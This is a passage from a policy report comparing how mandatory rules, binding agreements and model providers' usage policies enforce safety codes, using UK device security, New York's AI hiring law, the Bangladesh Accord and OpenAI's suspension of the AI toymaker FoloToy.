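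A change in method explains some of the American increase. In 2024 the researchers checked as many as 29 manufacturers per American shop, but in 2025 they checked only the 15 most popular, which are probably more likely to have a policy. In Britain they already used the limit of 15 in 2024, so the British figures for the last two years are easier to compare. The British law may also have directly raised the American figures, because a policy that a manufacturer publishes online to satisfy Currys also counts towards Walmart's figure.

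The 100% results show only that the sampled manufacturers had a policy, not that it included the timings the law requires. John Lewis had little room to improve, because nine of the ten manufacturers sampled there in 2023 already had a policy. Currys is a better example of change, because its count rose from 10 out of 15 in 2024 to 15 out of 15 a year later.

Amazon UK improved from 21% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but was still the lowest of the retailers sampled that year. This is a serious weakness in relying on shops. DSIT's researchers found that 88% of connected-device brands were on sale through online marketplaces and only 45% in other companies' physical shops, so a manufacturer that Currys turned away could still reach British customers. The researchers could not clearly link some of the brands in Amazon UK's top results to any manufacturer.

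The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the connected-device law, says the government wants to hold online marketplaces to the same product-safety standards as physical shops and published consultations on product-safety reform in March 2026. A similar AI law could require shops that buy chatbots to check that each supplier has published a way to report faults. Like the British law, it would work less well on companies that could reach their customers without going through those shops.

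### Enforcement so far

There is little public sign of enforcement. According to the guidance, OPSS will be "pragmatic and proportionate" and will take account of how new the law is. The two OPSS lists of enforcement actions covering April 2025 to March 2026 include none under the connected-device law. The listed actions deal with physical hazards from products such as plywood, toughened glass and toys.

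OPSS may still have acted, because its lists leave out informal warnings. When it inspected 28 makers of heat-soaked toughened glass, it served nine formal notices but warned 25 of the companies about their conduct. It may have sent similar warnings to device manufacturers. Unpublished warnings can correct the behaviour of the companies that receive them, but they do little to persuade other companies that they might be caught.

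OPSS could find possible cases in Copper Horse's published list of all 292 manufacturers without a policy. Some of them may not sell in Britain, and others may make only exempt products, but it could rule those out and write to the rest without testing any devices.

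## A legal duty with little enforcement: New York City's rule on AI in hiring

Like the British device law, New York City's law on AI in hiring requires companies to publish information on their websites. But while device makers know that they make devices, New York employers judge for themselves whether the hiring law covers them. The city has relied mostly on job applicants to report violations. The employers are deployers as this report uses the term, and most lease their hiring software from other companies.

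### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess people for jobs at an office in the city, or for remote jobs attached to one. The law covers screening out applicants, but not searching a database for people who haven't applied.

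The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. DCWP defines this narrowly to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results online. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them what the tool will assess.

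The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the interview stage, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

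The employer chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor but does not approve auditors, so they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), fines range from $375 to $1,500 per violation and can accumulate daily. Applicants can't sue under the law, but they can complain to the city. DCWP asks them to give the tool's name and type, which few applicants would know. The required notice doesn't have to name the tool, and an employer that breaks the notice rule may not have told applicants it uses one.

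### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked at the employers' websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything, which turned up two more audit reports.

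| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. About 5% of the sample had posted an audit, but the share may be lower among employers in general. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, to which they had added 14 employers already known to have posted audits. About 11 of those 14 would be expected in the sample. Without them, the figure would be 7 out of 380, or roughly 2%. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024 and also found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

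Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so these figures are not compliance rates. As a hypothetical example, if all 18 employers that posted audits used covered tools, the compliance rate would be 90% if 20 employers used them and 9% if 200 did. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

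A missing notice is even weaker evidence of non-compliance than a missing audit. Employers are allowed to send the notice by post or email, so the students could not have distinguished an employer that wrote to every applicant from one that told nobody.

### Exempt, hiding or unaware

Many employers may have posted nothing because the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 gave this reason. Some may use no automated tool, and others may give a tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. One employer could therefore have to audit software that another uses without an audit.

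Some employers seem to have misjudged whether the law covers them. The students found companies stating that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law can still apply if a score counts for more than any other factor. An employer could also change how it describes its hiring without changing how much attention its recruiters pay to the score. Outsiders have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement about whether the law applies.

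Other employers may have had an audit done and not published the result. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below 0.8. Auditors said in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

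An employer could save money by not publishing a bad result. Suppose that publishing it adds a 5% chance of a $400,000 discrimination case, an expected cost of $20,000. (These numbers are invented.) At $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting all year would cost $547,500 in fines. The employer would expect to save money by hiding the result if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 3.7%. A smaller fine would raise that threshold.

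Some employers may never have heard of the law. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, and the emails are a poor test because they told recipients about the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes how DCWP publicised the law while she ran the agency, including through roundtables and messages to business associations. State auditors nevertheless criticised the agency for doing too little.

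The first of these explanations has the best evidence because employers gave it themselves, although they had an obvious interest in doing so. The auditors' accounts show that some employers hid results, but not how many. Employers that don't know about the law need to be told about it, but this won't deter those hiding bad results unless they also have a reason to expect that somebody will find out.

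### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the public summaries. Their firm sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same totals. The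 state's auditors also found that DCWP had judged possible violations without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, which was available to help.

All 32 companies that DCWP checked had already published bias audits. Employers that had made some effort to comply were therefore more likely to be checked than those that had published nothing.

Complaints were supposed to fill that gap. The state's auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Mayuga told a city council committee in June 2025 that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, and DCWP later told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But with a complaints system this poor, the lack of complaints is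 very weak evidence that employers were complying.

To see how weak enforcement through complaints can be, suppose that one in 50 applicants affected by a violation realises it, and that one in 20 of those phones the city (both numbers are invented). If a quarter of the calls get through, the city hears from one affected applicant in 4,000. If an employer broke the law with 100 applicants a year, DCWP would receive a complaint about it roughly once every 40 years.

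DCWP had reasons for this approach. Mayuga said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Wright and colleagues say the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt write in their account of the state audit that the law allowed proactive enforcement. Either way, DCWP could read what employers published, as it did for the 32 companies it reviewed.

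DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations.

### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has since become more aggressive in other areas. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, took charge in January 2026 under a new mayor. His early priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions and the treatment of delivery workers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In June, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's article in National Law Review, still described tighter enforcement of the hiring law as dependent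 on DCWP carrying out the recommendations.

By the autumn, AI was getting more attention. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early concerns and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 seems to have become public during the year, so it is too early to say whether the extra staff will affect enforcement.

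### Smaller employers

DCWP's guidance mentions no minimum employer size, so the law would cover the ten-person chatbot company if it hired for a New York office and let a program's score determine whom it interviewed. There seem to be no figures on how many small employers use such tools or post audits. Wright and colleagues drew their sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers, and did not break down the results by company size.

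A small employer would also struggle to produce a meaningful audit from its own records. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool selects ten men and seven women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. DCWP therefore lets employers with too little data use test data or pool records with other employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

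Vendors are well placed to organise a pooled audit because they know who uses their tools. The law puts no duty on them, but five had posted audits within a month of enforcement starting, presumably because their customers needed them. For a small application company that sells hiring software, customer demand is probably a stronger reason to get an audit than the law. DLA Piper warns employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the legal requirements.

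### A young law with narrow definitions

The students searched only about four months after the city began enforcing the law. DCWP had not issued the final rules until that April, and bias auditing was a new business, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

This is a reasonable excuse for 2023, but progress afterwards was slow. The researchers found audits from 14 employers a month after enforcement began. By September 2024 a crowd-sourced list had reports from 25 companies, though two had since removed theirs, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

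The narrow definition is a better defence. If most employers let people make the decisions, few audits are due and the low numbers are no cause for concern. The law may also have changed employers' conduct in ways that a count of audits misses. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because the people who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was.

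Even so, the case suggests that making a voluntary code compulsory would not necessarily make it work. The law created a substantial *L* in the inequality *c* < *b* + *pL*, but *p* was probably close to zero for an employer that published nothing. Better enforcement alone might not have fixed this, since an inspector would still have had to work out which employers the law covered.

Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and collecting all the audits in one public place. The city could go further and make every employer above a certain size state whether it uses such a tool. DCWP could then ask some of the employers that answered "no" to show how they hire.

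## Garment factories in Bangladesh: a pledge that buyers could be made to keep

New York City had a law on hiring software but hardly any checks. No government required foreign clothing brands to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, but those that did paid for frequent safety checks in garment factories, and unions could hold them to their promises.

The Accord followed the April 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building that housed five garment factories. The collapse killed 1,134 workers, according to Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Many large buyers were already monitoring their suppliers through their own programmes. Unions and campaigners had been asking brands to sign a binding safety agreement since at least March 2012, but only two had done so. Partners for Dignity and Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) reports that the American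 company PVH signed after a television report showed how little it knew about its supply chain. Tchibo, a German retailer, followed. Gap negotiated for months and then refused because the commitments would be binding.

After the collapse, campaigners pressured H&M and then its competitors. More than 40 companies had signed by 23 May 2013 and 67 by early July, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Two years later there were 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

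### What the brands agreed to

The contract, the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), took inspections out of the hands of individual brands and factories:

- A committee chose the chief inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. Unions and companies had three seats each, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair.
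- The inspector had to finish each report within two weeks and publish it, with any repair plan, within six.
- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by a deadline. If a factory refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
- Unions could bring a complaint against a brand to the committee and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

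Brands also had obligations to the factories. They had to agree commercial terms that made repairs affordable, and keep their orders to main suppliers at about the same level for two years if this was commercially viable. They paid for the inspectorate in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. The Accord published a list of all the factories, and readers could look up safety problems such as a blocked fire exit, but it did not publish which brands used which factories.

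Acting together made the brands' threat much stronger. Suppose a factory sells equal amounts to five brands. If one objects to its wiring and leaves, the factory loses 20% of its sales and may find a less demanding customer. If four have signed the Accord, it loses 80% of its sales if it refuses to fix the wiring. In the inequality *c* < *b* + *pL*, the joint threat raised *L*, the inspections raised *p*, and the clause on affordable repairs was supposed to lower *c*.

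Arbitration discouraged free-riding among the brands themselves, because a brand that ignored its suppliers' faults now risked a legal case.

### Inspections and repairs

By May 2017 the Accord had more than 100 engineers, who made up to 500 follow-up visits a month to over 1,600 factories, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017). Each factory got a visit about every three or four months. The Accord had begun the warning procedure at 578 suppliers. By the spring of 2018 it had barred 96 factories from selling to any signatory (Anner, *Binding Power*, 2018).

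Repairs took longer than the five years the contract covered. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* put overall progress at 80% in late 2017, but only 120 factories had fixed every fault found in their first inspection. About 95% of factories had removed lockable gates, which can trap workers in a fire. Many of the remaining faults, such as missing fire alarms and weak structures, were more expensive to fix.

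The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), a national body that took over the inspections in 2020, reports that by 30 June 2026 engineers had found 156,325 faults at 1,773 factories and verified repairs to 81% of them. Nearly 30,000 faults were still unrepaired or awaiting a check. The 81% cannot be compared directly with the 2017 figure, because new factories have joined and engineers have found new faults since then. The 2017 figure also included repairs that factories had reported but nobody had verified, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* page on the programme.

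There was no control group, so some of these repairs might have happened anyway. Bangladesh's government had its own plan for fire safety, and factory owners wanted to avoid another collapse like Rana Plaza. But when an engineer orders a factory to replace its circuit breakers and later finds new ones, the inspection is a likely cause. Of the 969 factories that had inadequate breakers at the start, 83% had fully fixed the problem by March 2018. The engineers also found 50 factories in such danger of structural failure that workers had to leave temporarily. These inspection findings are stronger evidence of changed conduct than a rising score on a questionnaire, though they don't show how many lives the Accord saved.

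### Two arbitration cases

The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the cases but kept the brands' names secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the Accord.

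In one settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund to support supply chain workers. IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations behind the cases, said the brand had not made its factories fix hazards on time. The unions also accused it of failing to make the repairs affordable. The $2 million is less than $13,400 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. IndustriALL (2018) later confirmed that both brands had met the terms of their settlements.

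Two cases among some 200 brands in five years could mean that most brands kept their promises, or that unions could afford to pursue only a few that didn't. Each case took more than a year to settle, and secrecy spared the brands bad publicity. Still, the settlements show that breaking a promise could cost a brand money, whereas a company that ignored its pledges to the White House faced no penalty.

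### The buyers that refused to be bound

Several American retailers rejected the Accord because it involved unions and binding arbitration. They set up a parallel group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target and Gap. The Alliance also inspected buildings and required repairs, and any factory it suspended lost every Alliance member as a customer.

The Alliance covered between 600 and 700 factories, fewer than half as many as the Accord, but suspended 179 over five and a half years. That doesn't mean it was more effective, since it may have had worse suppliers or stricter rules. Still, the suspensions show that buyers can jointly threaten factories without letting unions take the buyers to arbitration. The arbitration clause probably mattered more for making the brands keep their own commitments.

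The best causal evidence in this case comes from a randomised experiment that Boudreau ran through the Alliance's programme. Bangladeshi law required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of managers and workers, but the government did little to enforce this. In 2017 and 2018 Boudreau randomly chose about half of 84 factories for early enforcement by the Alliance, while the others waited. Committee members at the chosen factories got two days of training and drew up an action plan. For six months they had to send the Alliance evidence within a few days of each required activity, and repeated failure could lead to suspension.

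The table shows the differences between the two groups. The first three rows are in standard deviations of the measures behind each index.

| Outcome | During enforcement | 3–4 months after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Physical safety and awareness | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.14 | +0.07 (not significant) |
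| Wages | −1.3% (not significant) | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Employment | −0.8% (not significant) | +0.6% (not significant) |

By the second visit, 56% of committees under enforcement had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were also somewhat more likely to use protective equipment and machines with proper guards. Factory clinics had about 15% fewer visits, but this result is only suggestive because just 62 factories had usable records.

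Both groups were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections, so the experiment tested extra pressure on one rule, not the Alliance as a whole. The control factories also knew they would face the same pressure later, and may have started complying early. The wage result is only weakly reassuring, since the 95% range during enforcement runs from roughly a 6% fall to a 4% rise.

Factory size made little difference to the gain in compliance. Boudreau's supplement puts the gain at 0.23 for the smaller half of factories and 0.19 for the larger half, a gap that could easily be chance. Management mattered more: during enforcement, compliance rose by 0.36 at factories where managers met workers more often to discuss production, and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 at the rest. Job satisfaction fell mainly at the factories with fewer meetings. The result on size is mildly encouraging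 for small firms, but the smallest factory had 50 employees and the average was about 1,100. A ten-person company might be willing to follow a code but have no one who knows how to run the process.

### What happened to workers' pay

*The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) studies garment workers across the country using six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. It estimates what would have happened without the reforms using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other industries. Working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract.

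This doesn't contradict Boudreau's results, because a safety committee is cheap and her experiment lasted less than a year, while Bossavie and colleagues measured the whole response to the disaster, including costly building repairs. That response also included a higher minimum wage, which may explain the early rise in pay. Their study therefore can't isolate the effect of the Accord, but it suggests that workers may bear some of the cost of safer buildings.

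### Costs, subcontractors and foreign control

Critics object that factories had to pay for repairs that brands demanded. The contract had a provision for this, but it let each brand decide whether to help through prices, loans or direct payments, and the arbitration case suggests that some did too little. The Accord launched a programme of direct financial support only in 2017, as it entered its final year, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The brands did pay for the inspections, which spared small factories one of the main costs of getting a certificate.

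A second criticism is that the programme missed many subcontractors. The Accord's public list included subcontractors that brands declared, but inspectors could not visit undeclared workshops. Together the Accord and the Alliance covered 60–70% of the industry, and the government was responsible for the rest. Bossavie and colleagues note that buyers became more reluctant to subcontract to smaller factories after the disaster. A brand may find it easier to drop a small supplier than to help it improve. The factory may then stay open, just as dangerous, and sell to someone else, like an expelled chemical distributor.

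Some opponents disliked the power the programme gave foreign companies. *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, says that multinationals moved operations out of the country after the disaster. Even if some did, garment exports still reached about $28.1 billion in 2017, according to the economists' column for VoxEU, though they might have been higher without the reforms. The factory owners' association negotiated a 281-day transition with the Accord, Just Style reported, before the national council took over the inspections.

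The programme still depends on brands wanting to take part. Over 190 brands signed again in 2018, and when the Alliance closed that year, 22 of its 29 members joined its successor. In September 2026 the International Accord, the current version of the programme, announced that it had 300 signatories, its highest number yet. They buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

### Why the buyers had so much power

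Without the disaster, the Accord might have remained an agreement with two signatories. Brands had known for years that Bangladeshi factories were dangerous, but in 2013 their customers found out too. If an industry's failures are small and scattered, such as wrong refund answers from thousands of chatbots, they may never draw that kind of public attention.

The industry's structure also helped. Clothing made up 81% of Bangladesh's exports in 2016, and the Alliance's 29 members accounted for most North American garment imports from the country. A factory that lost both groups of buyers had few comparable customers left. Card networks have similar power over small shops through contracts with banks, but a company with many unrelated customers is less vulnerable to pressure from any group of them.

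Finally, the Accord's engineers were mostly looking for visible problems, such as locked gates, that a second engineer could check. The Alliance had more trouble monitoring committees, which it did largely through the documents they sent in. Its records wrongly showed that 13 of the 36 committees that had begun the programme by Boudreau's second visit had carried out a risk assessment. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

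## AI toys: model providers as enforcers of safety rules

An application company depends on its model provider much as a Bangladeshi factory depended on its buyers, since its product stops working if the provider cuts it off. Providers already have a usage policy, the part of the contract that bans certain uses. A company can ignore a voluntary code, but it can't get access to a provider's model without accepting that provider's policy.

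In November 2025 OpenAI enforced its policy against FoloToy, a little-known Singapore start-up that sells talking toys. Like the ten-person chatbot company, FoloToy rents the model that its product runs on.

### The Kumma bear

The case began with *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), an annual report on dangerous toys by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG). PIRG tested four toys with built-in chatbots, including FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and told the testers where to find dangerous household objects and how to light a match. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, some of the dangerous advice came from tests with a model from another provider, Mistral.

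The testers had brought up a sexual topic themselves and kept asking about it. FoloToy later called such questions "edge-case prompts". PIRG argues that a child could pick up the words from an older sibling, and that a toy shouldn't be capable of such a conversation at all. That standard is reasonable, but the tests can't show how often children hear such answers in ordinary play.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings (Harding, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, 2025). FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, according to Futurism. The audit took about a week. AFP found that Kumma was on sale again at the same price by 27 November (*AI teddy back on the market*, The Star, 2025).

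FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as "a choice" and says that no regulator required it. This is true, but FoloToy made the choice amid very bad press. The company also seems to have promised to withdraw Kumma before OpenAI confirmed the suspension, so publicity may have done more than OpenAI to stop the sales.

### Which model the bear used next

AFP reported that FoloToy's website now listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But that same week, the page where owners choose Kumma's model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore concluded that the suspension was apparently over.

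OpenAI told Mashable in January that it had not reversed its suspension of FoloToy (*ChatGPT in children's toys*, 2026). In March it told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

OpenAI presumably knows whether it lifted the suspension, so access was probably never officially restored. It is still unclear which model Kumma used. FoloToy may have listed a model it could no longer use, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Landymore also suggests that it was using a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, but in that case the GPT-5.1 label would have been wrong. Another company with its own OpenAI account could also have relayed the answers. FoloToy did not respond when Mashable asked.

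The Chinese company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny toy as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from its domain. Either the advertising was false or the traffic was reaching OpenAI by another route. If a provider can't tell which companies are using its model, it will have trouble keeping out companies it has suspended.

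### The second test

In December R.J. Cross, who had tested Kumma for PIRG, asked it the same questions about sexual topics and matches. This time it deflected them. She told Mashable that she was glad but called the improvement "kind of the bare minimum".

An outsider had tested the product before and after the changes, which is better evidence than a company's own account of its audit. But FoloToy knew which questions Kumma had failed, and blocking a few known questions is much easier than making a toy safe in general. A harder test would have used new questions and longer conversations. In its December findings, PIRG also named Kumma among four toys that had told testers where to find dangerous objects, according to *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*. It is unclear whether Kumma gave that answer before or after the changes.

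The cause of the improvement is also unclear. FoloToy says it tightened its rules on topics and content, and enforces them through its own cloud system, whichever model supplies the answers. Landymore thinks the overhaul was largely a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. If he is right, some of the improvement came from the better model. The suspension, the publicity and the loss of sales came within days of each other, so how much each contributed can't be determined from this one case.

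### How a provider enforces its policy

OpenAI lets companies put its models in children's products. It told Mashable that these companies must obtain parental consent, obey child-safety and privacy law, and keep sexual and violent content away from minors. OpenAI runs automated classifiers on its traffic to detect harm to minors and gives developers free moderation tools. When it learns that a children's product breaks its policies, it warns or suspends the developer.

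Enforcement by model providers has some advantages over the other ways of enforcing a code. The contract already exists, and the provider doesn't need a court or an arbitrator to act on it. OpenAI took a day to suspend FoloToy, while each of the unions' arbitration cases in Bangladesh took more than a year to settle. One provider can also reach many small companies. PIRG thought at least four of the five toys in its December report relied partly on OpenAI's models.

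OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published its findings, so the weak point in this case was detection. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed Kumma's answers, or flagged them without anyone following up.

A provider also needs to know who a product is for, since an answer that is acceptable for an adult can break the rules when given to a five-year-old. It can often find out from the instructions that an application company normally sends to the model with each request. The instructions for a talking bear, for example, will probably mention children. A provider could search for such instructions and then test the products itself.

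OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, so other toymakers couldn't learn from the case what they would have to fix or how long they might be cut off.

### What five providers asked

In March 2026 PIRG published a study of how easily a toymaker could get access to leading models. It signed up as a developer with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to da Costa, in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG called itself "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which was a fairly strong hint to the providers that it planned to make AI toys.

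Four of the five model providers asked PIRG for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that acted as teddy bears for children, and each chatbot took less than 15 minutes to build.

*Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's unofficial rewrite of an NBC News story, identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The table's account of the providers' rules comes from that article, Landymore and Mashable. Meta, which is not in the table, also bars under-13s from its chatbot and asked no substantive questions.

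| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rules for companies that make children's products | Asked PIRG about children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Permits them with parental consent and safeguards | No |
| Google | 13 | Bans products that under-18s are likely to use | No |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms do not repeat the age limit | No |
| Anthropic | 18 | Permits them with extra safeguards | Yes |

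Anthropic's question did not stop PIRG from building the bear. The question may still be useful if Anthropic keeps the answers and checks on the companies that say yes, but the study was too short to show whether it does this. NBC's reporters also found that developers who register as individuals never see the extra conditions that companies must agree to for products minors can use.

Google has the strictest written rule of the four, yet PIRG found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 marketed as running on OpenAI's. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the model's name and others claimed to use both companies' models. Toymakers also have a reason to exaggerate, because a well-known model helps sell toys. But if even one of the five claims about Google is true, Google's ban failed to keep its model out of a toy.

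Cross told Landymore that a provider should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. Such a list would make checking much less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million developers and 500 of them make children's products. At five days per company, inspecting every developer would take about 22,700 inspectors working for a year. If the provider asked all developers whether they make products for children and inspected only the 500, it would need 11 or 12. Some toymakers would lie, but a false written answer would give the provider an easy reason to suspend them.

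Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested a stricter version to Mashable, in which companies would have to complete training or certification to become "vetted partners". She pointed out that a provider that waits for reports of misuse acts only after the damage has happened. Limiting the requirement to products for children or other high-risk uses would exempt most small companies.

### Switching to another model

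The harder it is for a toy maker to replace a model, the more a suspension by the provider affects it. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any one provider by default, and Kumma's owners could already choose between models from different companies. This arrangement has a safety benefit if FoloToy's own filters apply to all the models, but it also makes losing one provider much less serious for the company.

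Suppose a hypothetical toymaker earns $10,000 a week and proper safeguards would cost it $30,000. If a suspension by its model provider stopped sales for 15 weeks, it would lose $150,000, so the safeguards would be worth paying for if the chance of being caught was above 20%. If it could switch to another model within a week, it would lose at most $10,000. The safeguards would then cost more than the suspension even if the toymaker was certain to be caught, so better detection alone would not make them worth paying for.

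FoloToy probably lost more than a week's sales, because the press covered the story around the world. But most small companies' failures will never make the news, and for those companies a suspension might be the only penalty.

Providers could strengthen the threat by agreeing not to serve a company that one of them had suspended, much as the Accord's signatories all had to stop buying from a factory that refused repairs. Such an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law, which also discouraged the chemical makers from punishing each other. Providers would also need a fair way for a company to prove it had fixed the problem, since a mistaken suspension could put a ten-person firm out of business.

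A toymaker with some technical skill could get around even a joint ban by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. The model's developer can attach conditions to the licence, but it doesn't see the traffic and has no account to close. The toys would also lose whatever monitoring the previous provider had done.

### What providers gain from checking

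A model provider earns money from the companies that build on its models, while most of the harm from an unsafe toy falls on families. OpenAI told Mashable that developers are solely responsible for what their products say, and its services agreement appears to protect it from claims by third parties. Under those terms, OpenAI's main risk from an unsafe toy is damage to its reputation.

Chien thinks some legal responsibility should stay with OpenAI, because its size and resources make it better at detecting risks. Aaron Davis, a lawyer who reviewed the agreement for Mashable, doubts that OpenAI should be held responsible for every incident involving its model, though he thinks AI toys call for extra caution. Shared liability would give providers a stronger reason to check their customers. It might also lead them to refuse small companies, which bring in little revenue and could cause an expensive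 lawsuit.

Suspending FoloToy was an easy decision for OpenAI. It would be much harder to suspend a company the size of Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2025. Mattel had launched no AI product with OpenAI by the end of the year, and The National (2025) reports that it had become less keen on the partnership, so it is not yet known how OpenAI would enforce its rules against Mattel. Large customers may also get more help with safety. OpenAI says its sales team works with "managed customers" on safety, and a start-up that signs up with a credit card is unlikely to be one of them.

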